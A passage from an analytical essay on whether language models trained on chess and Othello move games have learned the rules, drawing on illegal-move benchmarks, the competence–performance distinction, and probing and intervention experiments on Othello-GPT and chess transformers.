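Cases like this refute premise 2 of the strict argument, that whoever has learned the rules obeys them. A defender can instead claim that whoever has learned the rules obeys them unless something interferes, such as haste or a lapse of memory. This weaker premise is far more plausible, but under it an illegal move counts against a model only if nothing interfered, and the defender has to show that nothing did. Anyone who calls an illegal move a slip also needs some evidence that the model knows the rule, and some account of what kept the model from applying it.

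### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) made famous the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of it. English grammar allows one clause inside another without limit, so "The move that the player that the arbiter warned made was illegal" is grammatical, though most readers get lost in it. On Chomsky's view, they get lost because of limited memory, not because they don't know a rule of grammar. He also lists distraction, shifts of attention, and errors "random or characteristic" among the things that interfere with performance. Because he includes characteristic errors, his account allows that people can know a rule and still break it in a regular pattern.

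The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). His main subject is image recognition, where programs make mistakes that no person would make. He argues that researchers should check whether the program and the people faced the same constraints before concluding that the program lacks some ability. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

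By that standard, it is fairer to compare a network that receives only a list of moves with a blindfold player than with a person looking at a board. Blindfold players sometimes try to move a piece that is no longer there. The comparison isn't exact, because a blindfold player has to remember the moves, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole list, like someone with a scoresheet but no board. But the player can spend ten minutes on a difficult position, while a network that outputs its move directly does about the same amount of computation for every token.

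Chomsky's distinction is also hard to apply to networks because the same parameters store what a network knows and apply it. Human memory serves many purposes besides grammar, so it makes sense to treat its limits as separate from knowledge of grammar. *Chess-World-Model*, the benchmark of ten million games, includes a test of transformers of four sizes, all trained on the same games to work out the state from the moves. The smallest, with about 3 million parameters, got the complete state right in 26.7% of positions in human games. The others scored 74.4%, 99.86% and 99.96%. It is hard to say whether the smallest network failed to learn how moves change the board or learned it and had no room to apply it. Comparing the same trained network under different circumstances avoids this problem, because its knowledge stays the same.

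### Where an illegal move comes from

Suppose White has a bishop on f1 and a pawn on e2, and a model plays f1b5, moving the bishop through the pawn. The model may have learned incorrectly that bishops can jump over pawns. It may instead have the right rule but represent the board incorrectly, with the pawn already on e4. Or it may have ranked a legal move highest, but random sampling selected f1b5 instead. An error in the answer format can similarly turn a legal choice into an invalid answer.

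Inarkiev's mistake fits none of these, because he presumably knew the rule, saw the board and made the move he intended, but didn't check whether his king was attacked. A model can make the same kind of oversight if it could work out that the move is illegal but has to answer before doing so.

These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the conditions:

- Greedy decoding removes errors that come from random sampling.
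- Showing the board removes errors that come from losing track of the pieces, as long as the model can read what it sees.
- Time to reason should reduce oversights.
- A wrong rule should go on causing errors under all three changes.

Toshniwal and colleagues graded their chess model's top predictions, and Li and colleagues did the same for Othello-GPT, so random sampling cannot explain either model's errors. The errors must have come from a wrong rule, a wrong representation of the board, or a failure to apply the rules to the board.

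Errors concentrated on one rule don't necessarily show ignorance of that rule, because some rules take more work to apply than others. A player needs to know only the piece and the two squares to see that a knight cannot move like a rook. To see that a knight is pinned, the player has to find the king and follow the line through the knight to an enemy piece. People who know both rules make more mistakes about the pin. We should therefore expect errors to concentrate on pins and checks, as they do in the chess experiments, whether a model doesn't know those rules or knows them and sometimes fails to apply them.

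The more useful comparison is with a player who does not know the rule. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning responded legally to all 17 checks in the positions that Pleiss and colleagues made from random opening moves. A player who did not know about check would have failed most of them, because most moves do nothing about a check. The model must therefore have had the rule in some usable form, so its failures on about a fifth of the checks on random boards look more like slips than ignorance of the rule. The same reasoning does not show that Qwen-Plus's overshoots in Ludo were slips, because a player who did not know the rule could have done about as well.

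### Losing track of the pieces

The experiments in *Chess-World-Model* come close to isolating errors in tracking the board. The network receives a game as a list of moves, each given as a starting square and an ending square. After every move, it has to output 75 facts: what stands on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether a pawn can be captured en passant (a special capture available for one turn only), and two counters. The task requires very little knowledge of which moves are legal. For most moves, the network only has to transfer whatever was on the starting square to the ending square. Special moves such as castling require a little more, but the network never has to determine whether a move is legal.

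The table shows the share of positions that the largest networks (35 to 43 million parameters) got entirely right. The last three networks are recurrent, which means they carry forward a running summary of the game instead of looking back at earlier moves. The last column excludes the counters.

| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, without counters |
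|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

The counters record the current move number and how long it has been since the last capture or pawn move. They matter for some draws but don't affect how the pieces may move, so the last column is more relevant to legality. Without the counters, Gated DeltaNet goes from the worst of the four networks to the second best. Most of the remaining errors are misplaced pieces. On the full-length random games, the networks were right about the turn, castling and en passant between 97.5% and 99.9% of the time, but about all 64 squares only 81% to 92% of the time.

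Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar input is not a simple explanation for these errors. The high scores on human games do not depend on repeated positions either, since the networks still scored between 99.93% and 99.98% when the test left out positions that had appeared in training.

The errors also come in runs. The random games of human length have about 70 positions each. If Mamba-3's 0.97% of wrong positions were independent, it would complete only about half of these games without an error, but it completed 89.4% of them. The games with errors had about six wrong positions on average. Differences in difficulty between games would explain part of this pattern, but a simple explanation for much of it is that once the model misplaces a piece, the mistake carries over to later positions.

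We cannot use these figures to estimate what share of illegal moves is caused by errors in tracking the board. During training, the networks received the correct board after every move, unlike a model trained only to continue games, and they never chose a move. A misplaced piece is also often irrelevant to the player's next move. The figures do show that even networks trained only to track the board make errors, and that they make more when the game is strange or long.

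Asking a chatbot to write down the current position seems to offer a direct check on whether it has tracked the board. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first 5 to 50 moves of 10,000 Lichess games and asked for the resulting position. They then played random four-move continuations from the model's board and measured what share were also legal on the real one. That share fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If the chance of an illegal move is the same at each step, a share of 0.015 implies that only about 35% of individual moves were legal (0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015).

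Harang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that GPT-4o's chance of producing a legal next move stayed near one. If so, it cannot have been choosing its moves from the board it wrote down. It may have tracked the position well enough to move legally but made mistakes when writing it out, or it may have picked common moves that happened to be legal without tracking the position at all. Harang and colleagues caution that a model that writes the board incorrectly may still be tracking it, because the error could be in the formatting.

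### When the model can ask for the board

*LLM Chess*, the benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, removes the need to track pieces from memory. Every turn starts a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, and the model can request the current board and the legal moves.

Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 75 illegal moves and 123 unusable replies per 1,000 moves. Sometimes a model had already requested the list of legal moves and then chose a move that was not on it. Ignorance of chess or a lapse of memory can't be the whole explanation in those cases, because the model failed to use information it had been given. Illegal moves in other experiments therefore need careful interpretation, since the same failure would look like ignorance there.

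Trouble with the test procedure can also hide what a model can do. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, lost 58% of its 31 games against an opponent that moved at random because it ran out of attempts or exchanges. Kolasani and colleagues then had a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family write the final answer after seeing one proposal from R1 and two from GPT-4.1 Mini, and every game ran to its natural end. Counting a draw as half a win, the combination scored 62.9%, compared with 32.3% for R1, 43.8% for GPT-4.1 and 30.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini on their own. R1's proposals were evidently useful, although it had often failed to finish games on its own.

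The format of the board can also affect a model's score. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% against the random mover with a diagram of chess symbols and 95.0% with the coded description of the position. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with both. o4-mini had learned the same rules in either case, so the difference must come from how well it could read or use the input.

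Kolasani and colleagues also removed the list of legal moves. With the coded description, o4-mini's score fell only from 95.0% to 86.7%, which could be chance over 30 games, while Grok 3 Mini's fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. These scores are for game results, so they measure legality only indirectly. But a model that didn't know the rules would depend heavily on the list, and o4-mini did not. Grok 3 Mini either knew the rules less well or needed more reasoning to apply them than its low setting allowed.

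### Asking the model what is legal

A person who knows a rule but breaks it by mistake will usually agree that the move was illegal when someone points it out. A chatbot can also be asked whether a move was legal. The closest published test used positions instead of moves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six chatbots 500 illegal chess positions, including boards with two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first rank. They told the models to check each position and, if it was illegal, to name the violation and return no score.

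Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of the positions, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Part of Kimi's shortfall comes from 41 requests that failed for technical reasons. None of these models is a current flagship. Gemini had the highest rate and was the only one that reasoned before answering, which fits the idea that checking takes time. But GPT-5.1 did nearly as well without reasoning, and Hu and colleagues note that some rejections could have come from a provider's filter.

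A high rejection rate on illegal positions is impressive only if the model also accepts legal ones, and these models often did not. Another part of the study gave the six models 500 legal positions without pawns, rotated 180 degrees so that the white pieces stood where black ones usually do. The models declined to score 1,367 of these 3,000 cases, compared with 355 before the rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367, they described the position as illegal or impossible. A model that rejected any odd-looking position would do well on the illegal boards and also make this mistake on the rotated ones.

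The reasons the models gave are more informative than the rates. In 818 answers, the models wrote that one side had more than one king. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered "Illegal position: White has two kings (on d1 and e1)". Every rotated board had exactly one king of each colour, so the models were applying a correct rule to a board they had misread. This also matters for the test of showing the board, because a model can misread a position that is in its prompt.

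The illegal positions that a model accepted are harder to interpret. DeepSeek Chat gave a numerical score to 279 of them. It would be surprising if it did not know that each side has one king, since any introduction to chess includes this rule. It more probably produced the score that the task seemed to call for without checking the position, but this is a guess that the test cannot confirm. Many of the positions also broke more than one rule, so the overall rates cannot be matched to particular rules.

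A closer test would mix each model's own illegal moves with legal moves from the same positions and ask the model, in a new conversation, which ones the rules allow. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kolasani and colleagues did this. If a model picked out its own illegal moves and accepted the legal ones, that would be good evidence that the illegal moves were slips. A correct statement of the rule is weaker evidence, because text about chess explains the rule so often that a model could repeat the explanation without being able to use it on a board. A person who explained how the queen moves and then jumped it over another piece would seem to have slipped, but Marcus takes the same behavior from ChatGPT as a sign that it had no proper model of the game.

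### Random errors at the same rate

Vafa and colleagues tested whether their taxi model, which had learned from random walks through Manhattan, had the right map of the streets and only occasionally made a random mistake. They added random errors to the true street map at the model's own error rate, then applied the same algorithm they had used to reconstruct a map from the model's routes. The resulting map was far more coherent than the model's.

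The two sources of routes had the same error rate, so the rate cannot explain the difference. Two drivers can each take one wrong turn in a thousand, one because he is occasionally distracted and the other because he thinks there is a bridge where there isn't one. The distracted driver will make his mistakes all over the city, while the other will keep making his at the same place.

The result is strong evidence against purely random slips, but slips need not be random, as Chomsky's phrase "random or characteristic" allows. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the same model starts with the right position and loses it on long rides. A driver with an accurate map who thinks he is two blocks north of his real position will try to take turns that exist on the map but not where he is. He will keep doing this until he finds his place again, and a map drawn from his route will contain false streets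 in a pattern. The noise control therefore cannot distinguish a wrong map from a right map with a lost position. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the model's estimate of its position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened that estimate, the compression score improved.

### How people compare

The official rules of chess set penalties for illegal moves, on the assumption that people who know the rules will sometimes break them. Under the Laws of Chess that FIDE, the international federation, brought into force in January 2023, the arbiter adds two minutes to the opponent's clock after a player's first completed illegal move in a standard game. The players then return to the position before the error and continue. A second illegal move by the same player loses the game, or draws it if the opponent could not possibly give checkmate. Pleiss and colleagues are stricter with their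 models. They penalize any illegal move as heavily as being checkmated, and treat the share of illegal moves as a direct indicator of reasoning ability.

It is hard to find out how often people make illegal moves. Game records normally leave out illegal moves that players took back, and chess websites block them. The FIDE penalty gives a rough limit. A player who made illegal moves independently 1% of the time would forfeit about one 40-move game in 16 by making a second illegal move. Experienced players don't lose that many games this way, so their rate at a visible board, with time to think, must be well below 1%. A model whose moves are legal 99.85% of the time would forfeit about one game in 600 under the same rule.

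So premise 2 is false of people, though it is nearly true under ordinary tournament conditions. Someone who sat at a board with plenty of time and made illegal moves on half of her turns could not reasonably blame them all on slips. The comparison is much less clear for people playing blindfold or with seconds left on the clock. They make more mistakes, and many of the models in these experiments played under conditions closer to theirs.

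The random boards that Pleiss and colleagues used would be a good place to compare the models with people, but there is no human baseline for these positions. Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with random legal moves and with Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that they limited to two seconds a move. A person who knew the rules would probably take longer over such a board without breaking them much more often. If so, the models' sharp rise in illegal moves is unlike human play.

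A comparison that met Firestone's standard would need at least two groups of people. One group would see a normal board and have as much time as they liked. The other would read the coded description, with no board to set up, and have to answer almost at once, as the models did at their lowest reasoning settings. If the hurried group's rate of illegal moves rose as steeply from familiar to random positions as the models' did, the models' rise would be weak evidence that they lacked the rules. If both groups still made almost only legal moves, it would be much less plausible that the models' illegal moves were slips.

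### When everything counts as a slip

Anyone who wants to say that a model knows the rules can call each of its illegal moves a slip. The same reasoning would let us say that even the untrained Othello-GPT knew the rules perfectly and failed to apply them on nearly every turn. Linguists have similarly complained that Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance lets a theorist protect any proposed grammar by blaming contrary evidence on performance.

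The appeal avoids this only if it makes predictions that could fail. Its defender has to say what interfered and what should happen without the interference. For GPT-5 on the random boards, the defender might propose that the model had too little opportunity to check its moves. More reasoning should then reduce the rate of illegal moves, and the rate did fall from 65.0% to 12.4%. If still more reasoning brought it close to zero, that would support the same explanation. If it stayed at 12.4% however long the model reasoned, the defender would have to name another testable interference or accept that the model did not know all the rules.

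If a model has learned a rule and sometimes fails to apply it, then the rule explains why its moves are usually legal. This is not true of an untrained network, whose few legal moves can be explained by chance. It is plausible for a model that gets out of check in unfamiliar positions, where most of the available moves would leave the king under attack.

The claim that a model hasn't learned the rules must also be open to counterevidence. If a skeptic treats every illegal move as proof of ignorance and every legal move on an unusual board as imitation, then nothing the model does could count as evidence that it has learned the rules.

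If a person makes an illegal move, then returns to the position later and makes it again, we begin to suspect that they have the rule wrong. But a network under greedy decoding repeats its move whenever it receives the same input, whatever caused the error, so the repetition adds no evidence. An experimenter can instead make small changes that do not affect the rule in question, such as moving a distant pawn one square or reaching the position by a different order of moves. If the model keeps moving pinned knights through all these changes, it probably has no working rule about pins. If the error disappears when a distant pawn moves, the model can apply the rule in nearly the same position, and the remaining question is why it failed to in the original one.

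## What the model computes inside

Testing a model on slightly changed positions can show how widely it applies a rule, but not how it produces its moves. Many people think that learning a rule depends on this too. For example, one Othello program might keep a board, update it after each move and search for lines of discs it can trap. Another might look up the game so far in a vast table that gives a legal next move for each record. If the table covered every possible game, both programs would always make legal moves, but few people would say that the second had learned the rules.

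In Kenneth Li's parable, a crow that has overheard games of Othello begins calling out legal moves, and seeds on the windowsill turn out to be arranged like the pieces on the board. The seeds suggest that the crow is keeping track of the game. Experimenters can examine a network more thoroughly, because they can record every number in its calculations, change any of them and rerun the rest of the calculation, but it is difficult to find out what the numbers represent.

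### Reading a board from the activations

Othello-GPT keeps a list of 512 numbers, called a vector, for each move in the game so far, and each of its eight layers adds its output to that vector. One part of a layer, called attention, copies information from the vectors of earlier moves. A second part then processes each vector separately. After the eighth layer, the network turns the vector for the latest move into a probability for each square. The vectors between layers are called activations.

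Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square of the board in four steps:

1. They fed games into the network and recorded the activations at one layer after each move.
2. They used the rules of Othello to work out whether the square was black, white or empty at that point.
3. They trained a small classifier to predict this from the 512 numbers, leaving Othello-GPT itself unchanged.
4. They tested the classifier on activations that it had not trained on.

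The simplest kind of probe is linear. It scores each of the three answers with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and picks the one with the highest score. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, and its error rate fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, or about one square per board. On the network trained on championship games, the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, or six per board.

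These results leave open whether the network represented the board or the probe worked it out. The activations carry information about the moves, and the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues partly answered it by training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. That probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares, so a powerful probe was not enough on its own. But training might only have put the moves into a form that made the board easier for a probe to work out.

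A probe can also find information that the network does not use. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network on generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe on its activations identified a player's favoured corner up to 99% of the time. But a probe on a second network, trained on games without such players, also identified it 93% of the time. Nothing in the second network's training would have led it to represent a player's favoured corner, but the probe could infer it from the board, since a player who favours a corner soon fills it with discs.

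### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed it partway through the calculation. Suppose that Black is to move, with a black disc on D5, a white disc on E5 and nothing on F5. Black can play F5, which traps the white disc. Now suppose the experimenters make the network represent E5 as black, without changing the list of moves it received. F5 would no longer trap anything in that row, so the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

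The researchers made the change by adjusting the activations a little at a time until the probe's output matched the new board. They started at the fourth layer and repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because the later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction.

The score compares the legal moves on the changed board with an equal number of the network's highest-ranked moves. Each illegal move in the network's set and each legal move missing from it counts as one error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if it had ignored the change. Because the two sets are the same size, each illegal move in the network's set means a legal one is missing. Errors therefore come in pairs, so at most about 6% of cases could have contained any.

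In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never have reached the changed board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to these boards, so the network cannot have memorized which moves usually follow them. It must have computed its predictions from an internal representation of the discs on the squares.

Li and colleagues also made these changes one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell, to find out which squares mattered for that prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, presumably because strong players choose their moves for reasons beyond legality.

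### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each square "black", "white" or "empty", and their accuracy never exceeded 75%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%.

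The choice of labels matters so much because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can pick out exactly these two cases, so a linear probe cannot recover black and white from a network that stores "mine" and "yours". Storing the board this way also suits the game, since the rules are the same for both players and a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs.

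A linear probe does so little calculation that it could hardly work out the flips by itself, so its success is much better evidence that the network represents the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the method works even on a network with a single layer. In the eight-layer network, the probe already identified about 91% of squares correctly after the first layer, though that still left about six squares wrong on each board.

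With linear probes, changing the board also became much simpler. For each square, the probe's weights give a direction in the space of activations for "mine", another for "yours" and a third for "empty". Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the relevant direction to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where x is the vector of activations, d is the direction and α sets how hard to push. The table shows average errors per case, scored in the same way as before.

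| Change | Errors if the change had no effect | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Cancel a flip made by the last move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

For the last row, they trained separate probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs from the network's activations. The network's predicted moves changed largely as they should if that disc had not been flipped, so the network seems to represent which discs a move flips as well as the resulting position.

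Baldwin went furthest, replacing the whole vector for the latest move with one he calculated from a different game's board. This destroyed anything in the vector that the board did not capture. In his examples, the network still separated legal from illegal moves, though less cleanly than usual. Across about 28,000 replacements, the results were best at layers 4 and 5, whereas his probes were most accurate at layer 6. The network tended to rebuild the original board if he replaced the vector earlier, while later replacements erased part of the work of finding legal moves. The layer where a probe reads the board most accurately may therefore not be the layer where the network uses it most.

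Baldwin's smaller changes sometimes had side effects. In one case he turned the disc on A1 from white to black, which should have left the legal moves unchanged. The disc on B2 also turned black, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin had intended but illegal on the one the network now represented.

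*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the experiments by Li and colleagues as striking evidence that the network maintains an internal board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the network as having learned a hidden model of the rules too. Probes and edits support the first claim much better than the second. They show what the network represents and that its moves depend on it, but not how the network computes the board from the moves or uses it to choose the next one.

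Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this becomes more common as the game goes on. This qualifies the first claim, because it is a sign that the network does not always find the board before the moves. Changing the board inside the network still changes the predictions at that stage, as the table shows, so they suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so a simpler test might often be enough. The correct full board also becomes harder to find in the network towards the end of the game, either because the network no longer needs it or because it has trouble computing it.

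### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of the network, which is that it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict legal moves. In the summer of 2024, a team in a research training programme run by Neel Nanda investigated how the network carries out each step. They concluded that the network most likely uses many independent heuristics, each limited to a small part of the board.

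One heuristic in the first two layers pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" (the opponent's colour) if B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has played A4.

That is usually a good guess. Suppose, for example, that White has just played A4 and Black is about to move. A disc on A4 can trap discs along the row to its right. If B4 and C4 were black and D4 was white, the move has turned B4 and C4 white, so all three discs now belong to Black's opponent, as the heuristic predicts. The heuristic does not need to check whether D4 is occupied, because that square holds a disc from the start of the game.

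Suppose instead that B4, C4, D4 and E4 were all black and F4 was empty. White has no disc at the far end of the row, so A4 traps nothing there, though the move could still be legal if it trapped a disc in the column. The heuristic still pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards white, which is wrong for all three. According to the team, the network takes longer to settle on the right colours in cases like this, but other heuristics in later layers eventually correct the mistake.

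The heuristic uses only information available early in the network. Since discs stay where the players put them, the network can compute which squares are empty almost directly from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first round of attention. Colours take longer to compute because they depend on every flip so far.

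The team found other evidence for the first step. They tracked how the network represented individual squares and saw the represented colour switch back and forth from layer to layer. This would be expected if many imperfect rules each contributed to the result, but there is no obvious reason for it to happen in a network that worked through the game in order.

In the second step, the researchers looked at neurons, the individual units inside each layer. A legal move needs a line of enemy discs between the empty square and one of the player's own discs. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when some group of patterns was present. In three of the later layers, neurons that respond to patterns for only one move accurately detected 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard.

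When the team switched off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5%, and other moves hardly changed. This drop is in the expected direction, but it is so small that many neurons must contribute to each prediction. In the last layer, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%. The team suggests that these neurons reduce the probability of moves that would otherwise be rated too likely, because random games make every legal move equally likely.

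Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. Edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game and more often legal later, so the move number gives some information about which moves are legal, even without the board position.

The team presented these findings as an interim report. They had traced a few heuristics in detail and inferred that the rest of the network works similarly. They said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the heuristics. The coverage figures do not rule it out either, because patterns that the search did not match to a neuron might depend on neurons that respond to several moves, on combinations of neurons, or on something more general.

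### Seven more language models

The probe and heuristics results come from versions of one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same two collections of games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text did no better on the full set, and often did worse with less data.

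Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They gave two models the same unfinished games, recorded each model's last-layer activations, and looked for a linear transformation to map one model's activations onto the other's. On random games, the average similarity after the transformation ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, depending on the pair of models and the method. They take this as evidence that the models learn the layout of the board, and as stronger evidence than the earlier probes. In their examples, the square whose representation was closest to that of the predicted square was also next to it on the board.

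The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it measures how similar the models are to one another, and two models could be similar because both had learned which moves tend to come at which stage of a game. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their illegal-move rates on random games ranged from 26.8% to 37.8%. The most similar pair, Bart and Mistral, made illegal moves about a third of the time, so what they had in common was not accurate knowledge of the rules. The same comparison between the fully trained models would be more informative.

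Yuan and Søgaard also had their fully trained models produce two moves in a row, and error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is hard to explain, because a model that errs less than once in a thousand moves should have an error rate below about 0.2% over two moves, provided that the position after its own first move is no harder than the others. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of planning ahead, but making two legal moves in a row requires no plan.

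### Chess models and their probes

The evidence from chess seems to be against models using an internal board to predict moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to read the board from each of their 24 chess models, and concluded that the board has no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

In one test, an opponent played, on each turn, the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this should have caused many illegal moves. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent caused an illegal move in 54.1% of games, fewer than the 67.3% for an opponent that moved at random.

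Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients, one for the prediction of the next token and one for the probe's reading of the board. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter that prediction's error most. If the two predictions relied on the same features, the gradients should often point in similar or opposite directions. On average they were almost perpendicular in every model, with a cosine between 0 and 0.034. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of these models' vectors, would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

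Another test was whether the illegal moves caused by the probe-confusing opponent were legal on the board that the probe read from the model's activations, as they might be if the model had the wrong board. For the models trained on the three largest collections, only 2.3% to 19.3% of the illegal moves were legal on that board. The paper's text describes these percentages the other way round, but only the description in the table's caption fits the paper's conclusion.

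Balogh and Jelasity trained half of the models to predict the board as well as the next token. On the largest random collection, this raised the probe's accuracy in reading the board inside the network from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, but the legal-move rate did not improve, going from 99.86% to 99.85%.

These findings are compatible with the Othello experiments, mainly because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts its activations into probabilities, so any use of the board to work out legal moves must happen earlier. Li and colleagues began their changes at the fourth of eight layers, and Baldwin's replacements worked best around the middle. A board in the last layer of the chess models could be left over from a calculation that had already used it. In the models trained on both tasks, it could also be a separate output that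 the network produces only for the probe.

The labels also differed. The chess probes classified each piece as black or white, the coding on which linear probes failed in Othello. They were still fairly accurate, perhaps because the chess models represent colour both as black or white and as the player's own or the opponent's. But a probe with 95.5% accuracy misreads about three squares per board on average, so an opponent that exploits the probe's mistakes may only be finding positions where the probe fails and the network does not.

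The illegal moves could also come from a network that represents the board correctly and uses it, but misjudges whether a piece is pinned. Its move would be illegal on both the probe's board and the real one, which is what Balogh and Jelasity found. The same would happen if the network ignored the board. Joint training is ambiguous in a similar way, because a more accurate board would not help a network that misapplies the rules.

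Balogh and Jelasity did not repeat the step from the Othello experiments of changing the represented board and observing the effect on the next move. To compare the two games properly, someone would need to probe their models at the middle layers, label each piece as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, remove a piece from the represented board and check whether the predicted moves changed to match. Karvonen had already argued that the represented board plays a causal role in his own chess network, and Balogh and Jelasity cite his work as one source of the hypothesis they tested. Without an experiment that edits the board, their results mainly show that the accuracy of a last-layer probe is a poor guide to whether a model's moves will be legal.

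### Can a collection of heuristics amount to a rule?

People who think that the method matters can use the 2024 finding to argue that Othello-GPT has not learned the rules:

1. A model has learned a rule only if it has a general procedure for applying it.
2. Othello-GPT produces its moves with many local heuristics.
3. A collection of local heuristics is not a general procedure.
4. Therefore Othello-GPT has not learned the rules.

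Premise 2 is plausible but unproven, given the team's caveat. The main objection is to premise 3. If the heuristics together cover every case, they produce the same moves as the rule, and it is unclear what the network lacks.

For a board of this size, the rule for legal moves can be written out as a list of 1,036 patterns. For example, a player moving to the corner square A1 can trap discs along the row, the column or the diagonal, and the line of enemy discs in each direction can be from one to six long. That gives 18 patterns, and a move to an empty A1 is legal if and only if at least one of them is present. A player who knew where every disc was and checked the whole list would never make an illegal move or miss a legal one.

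Many chess programs store a table of the squares that a knight can reach from each of the 64 squares, and look up the answer instead of calculating it. People still credit such a program with the rule for knights, but a programmer derived the table from the rule and can check that it is complete. A network that stores a similar list builds it from examples, so it may lack entries for cases that seldom came up in training.

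A list and a general procedure therefore give different results only where the list has gaps. A larger board would expose such gaps. Someone who understands Othello can play it on a ten-by-ten board without new instruction, but separate detectors for each pattern on an eight-by-eight board would not cover the extra squares. This test cannot be run on Othello-GPT, because it has no tokens for those squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for generality within the existing board. Its probes treat squares and colours as distinct concepts, whereas ordinary probes learn a separate direction for every combination of the two. If the network represents "mine" in a related way on every square, as the title suggests, at least one part of its method is more general than a list.

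Gaps are more likely in the first step, where the network works out the board. A detector for a legal-move pattern gives the right answer whenever the board is right, but the A4 heuristic is sometimes wrong and depends on other heuristics to correct it. In some positions, several heuristics may be wrong at once, with too few others to correct them. The 2024 team suggested that the network's rare illegal moves, about one in 10,000, might come from such positions, but they had not checked. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examines rule violations in the same network, using linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features without needing labels in advance. Researchers could test the 2024 suggestion directly by building legal games in which known heuristics fail together. If the network then made far more illegal moves than usual, the heuristics would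 explain its errors as well as its legal moves.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues, describes a network that does use one general procedure. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on fewer than a third of the possible pairs, yet it learned to answer the others correctly.

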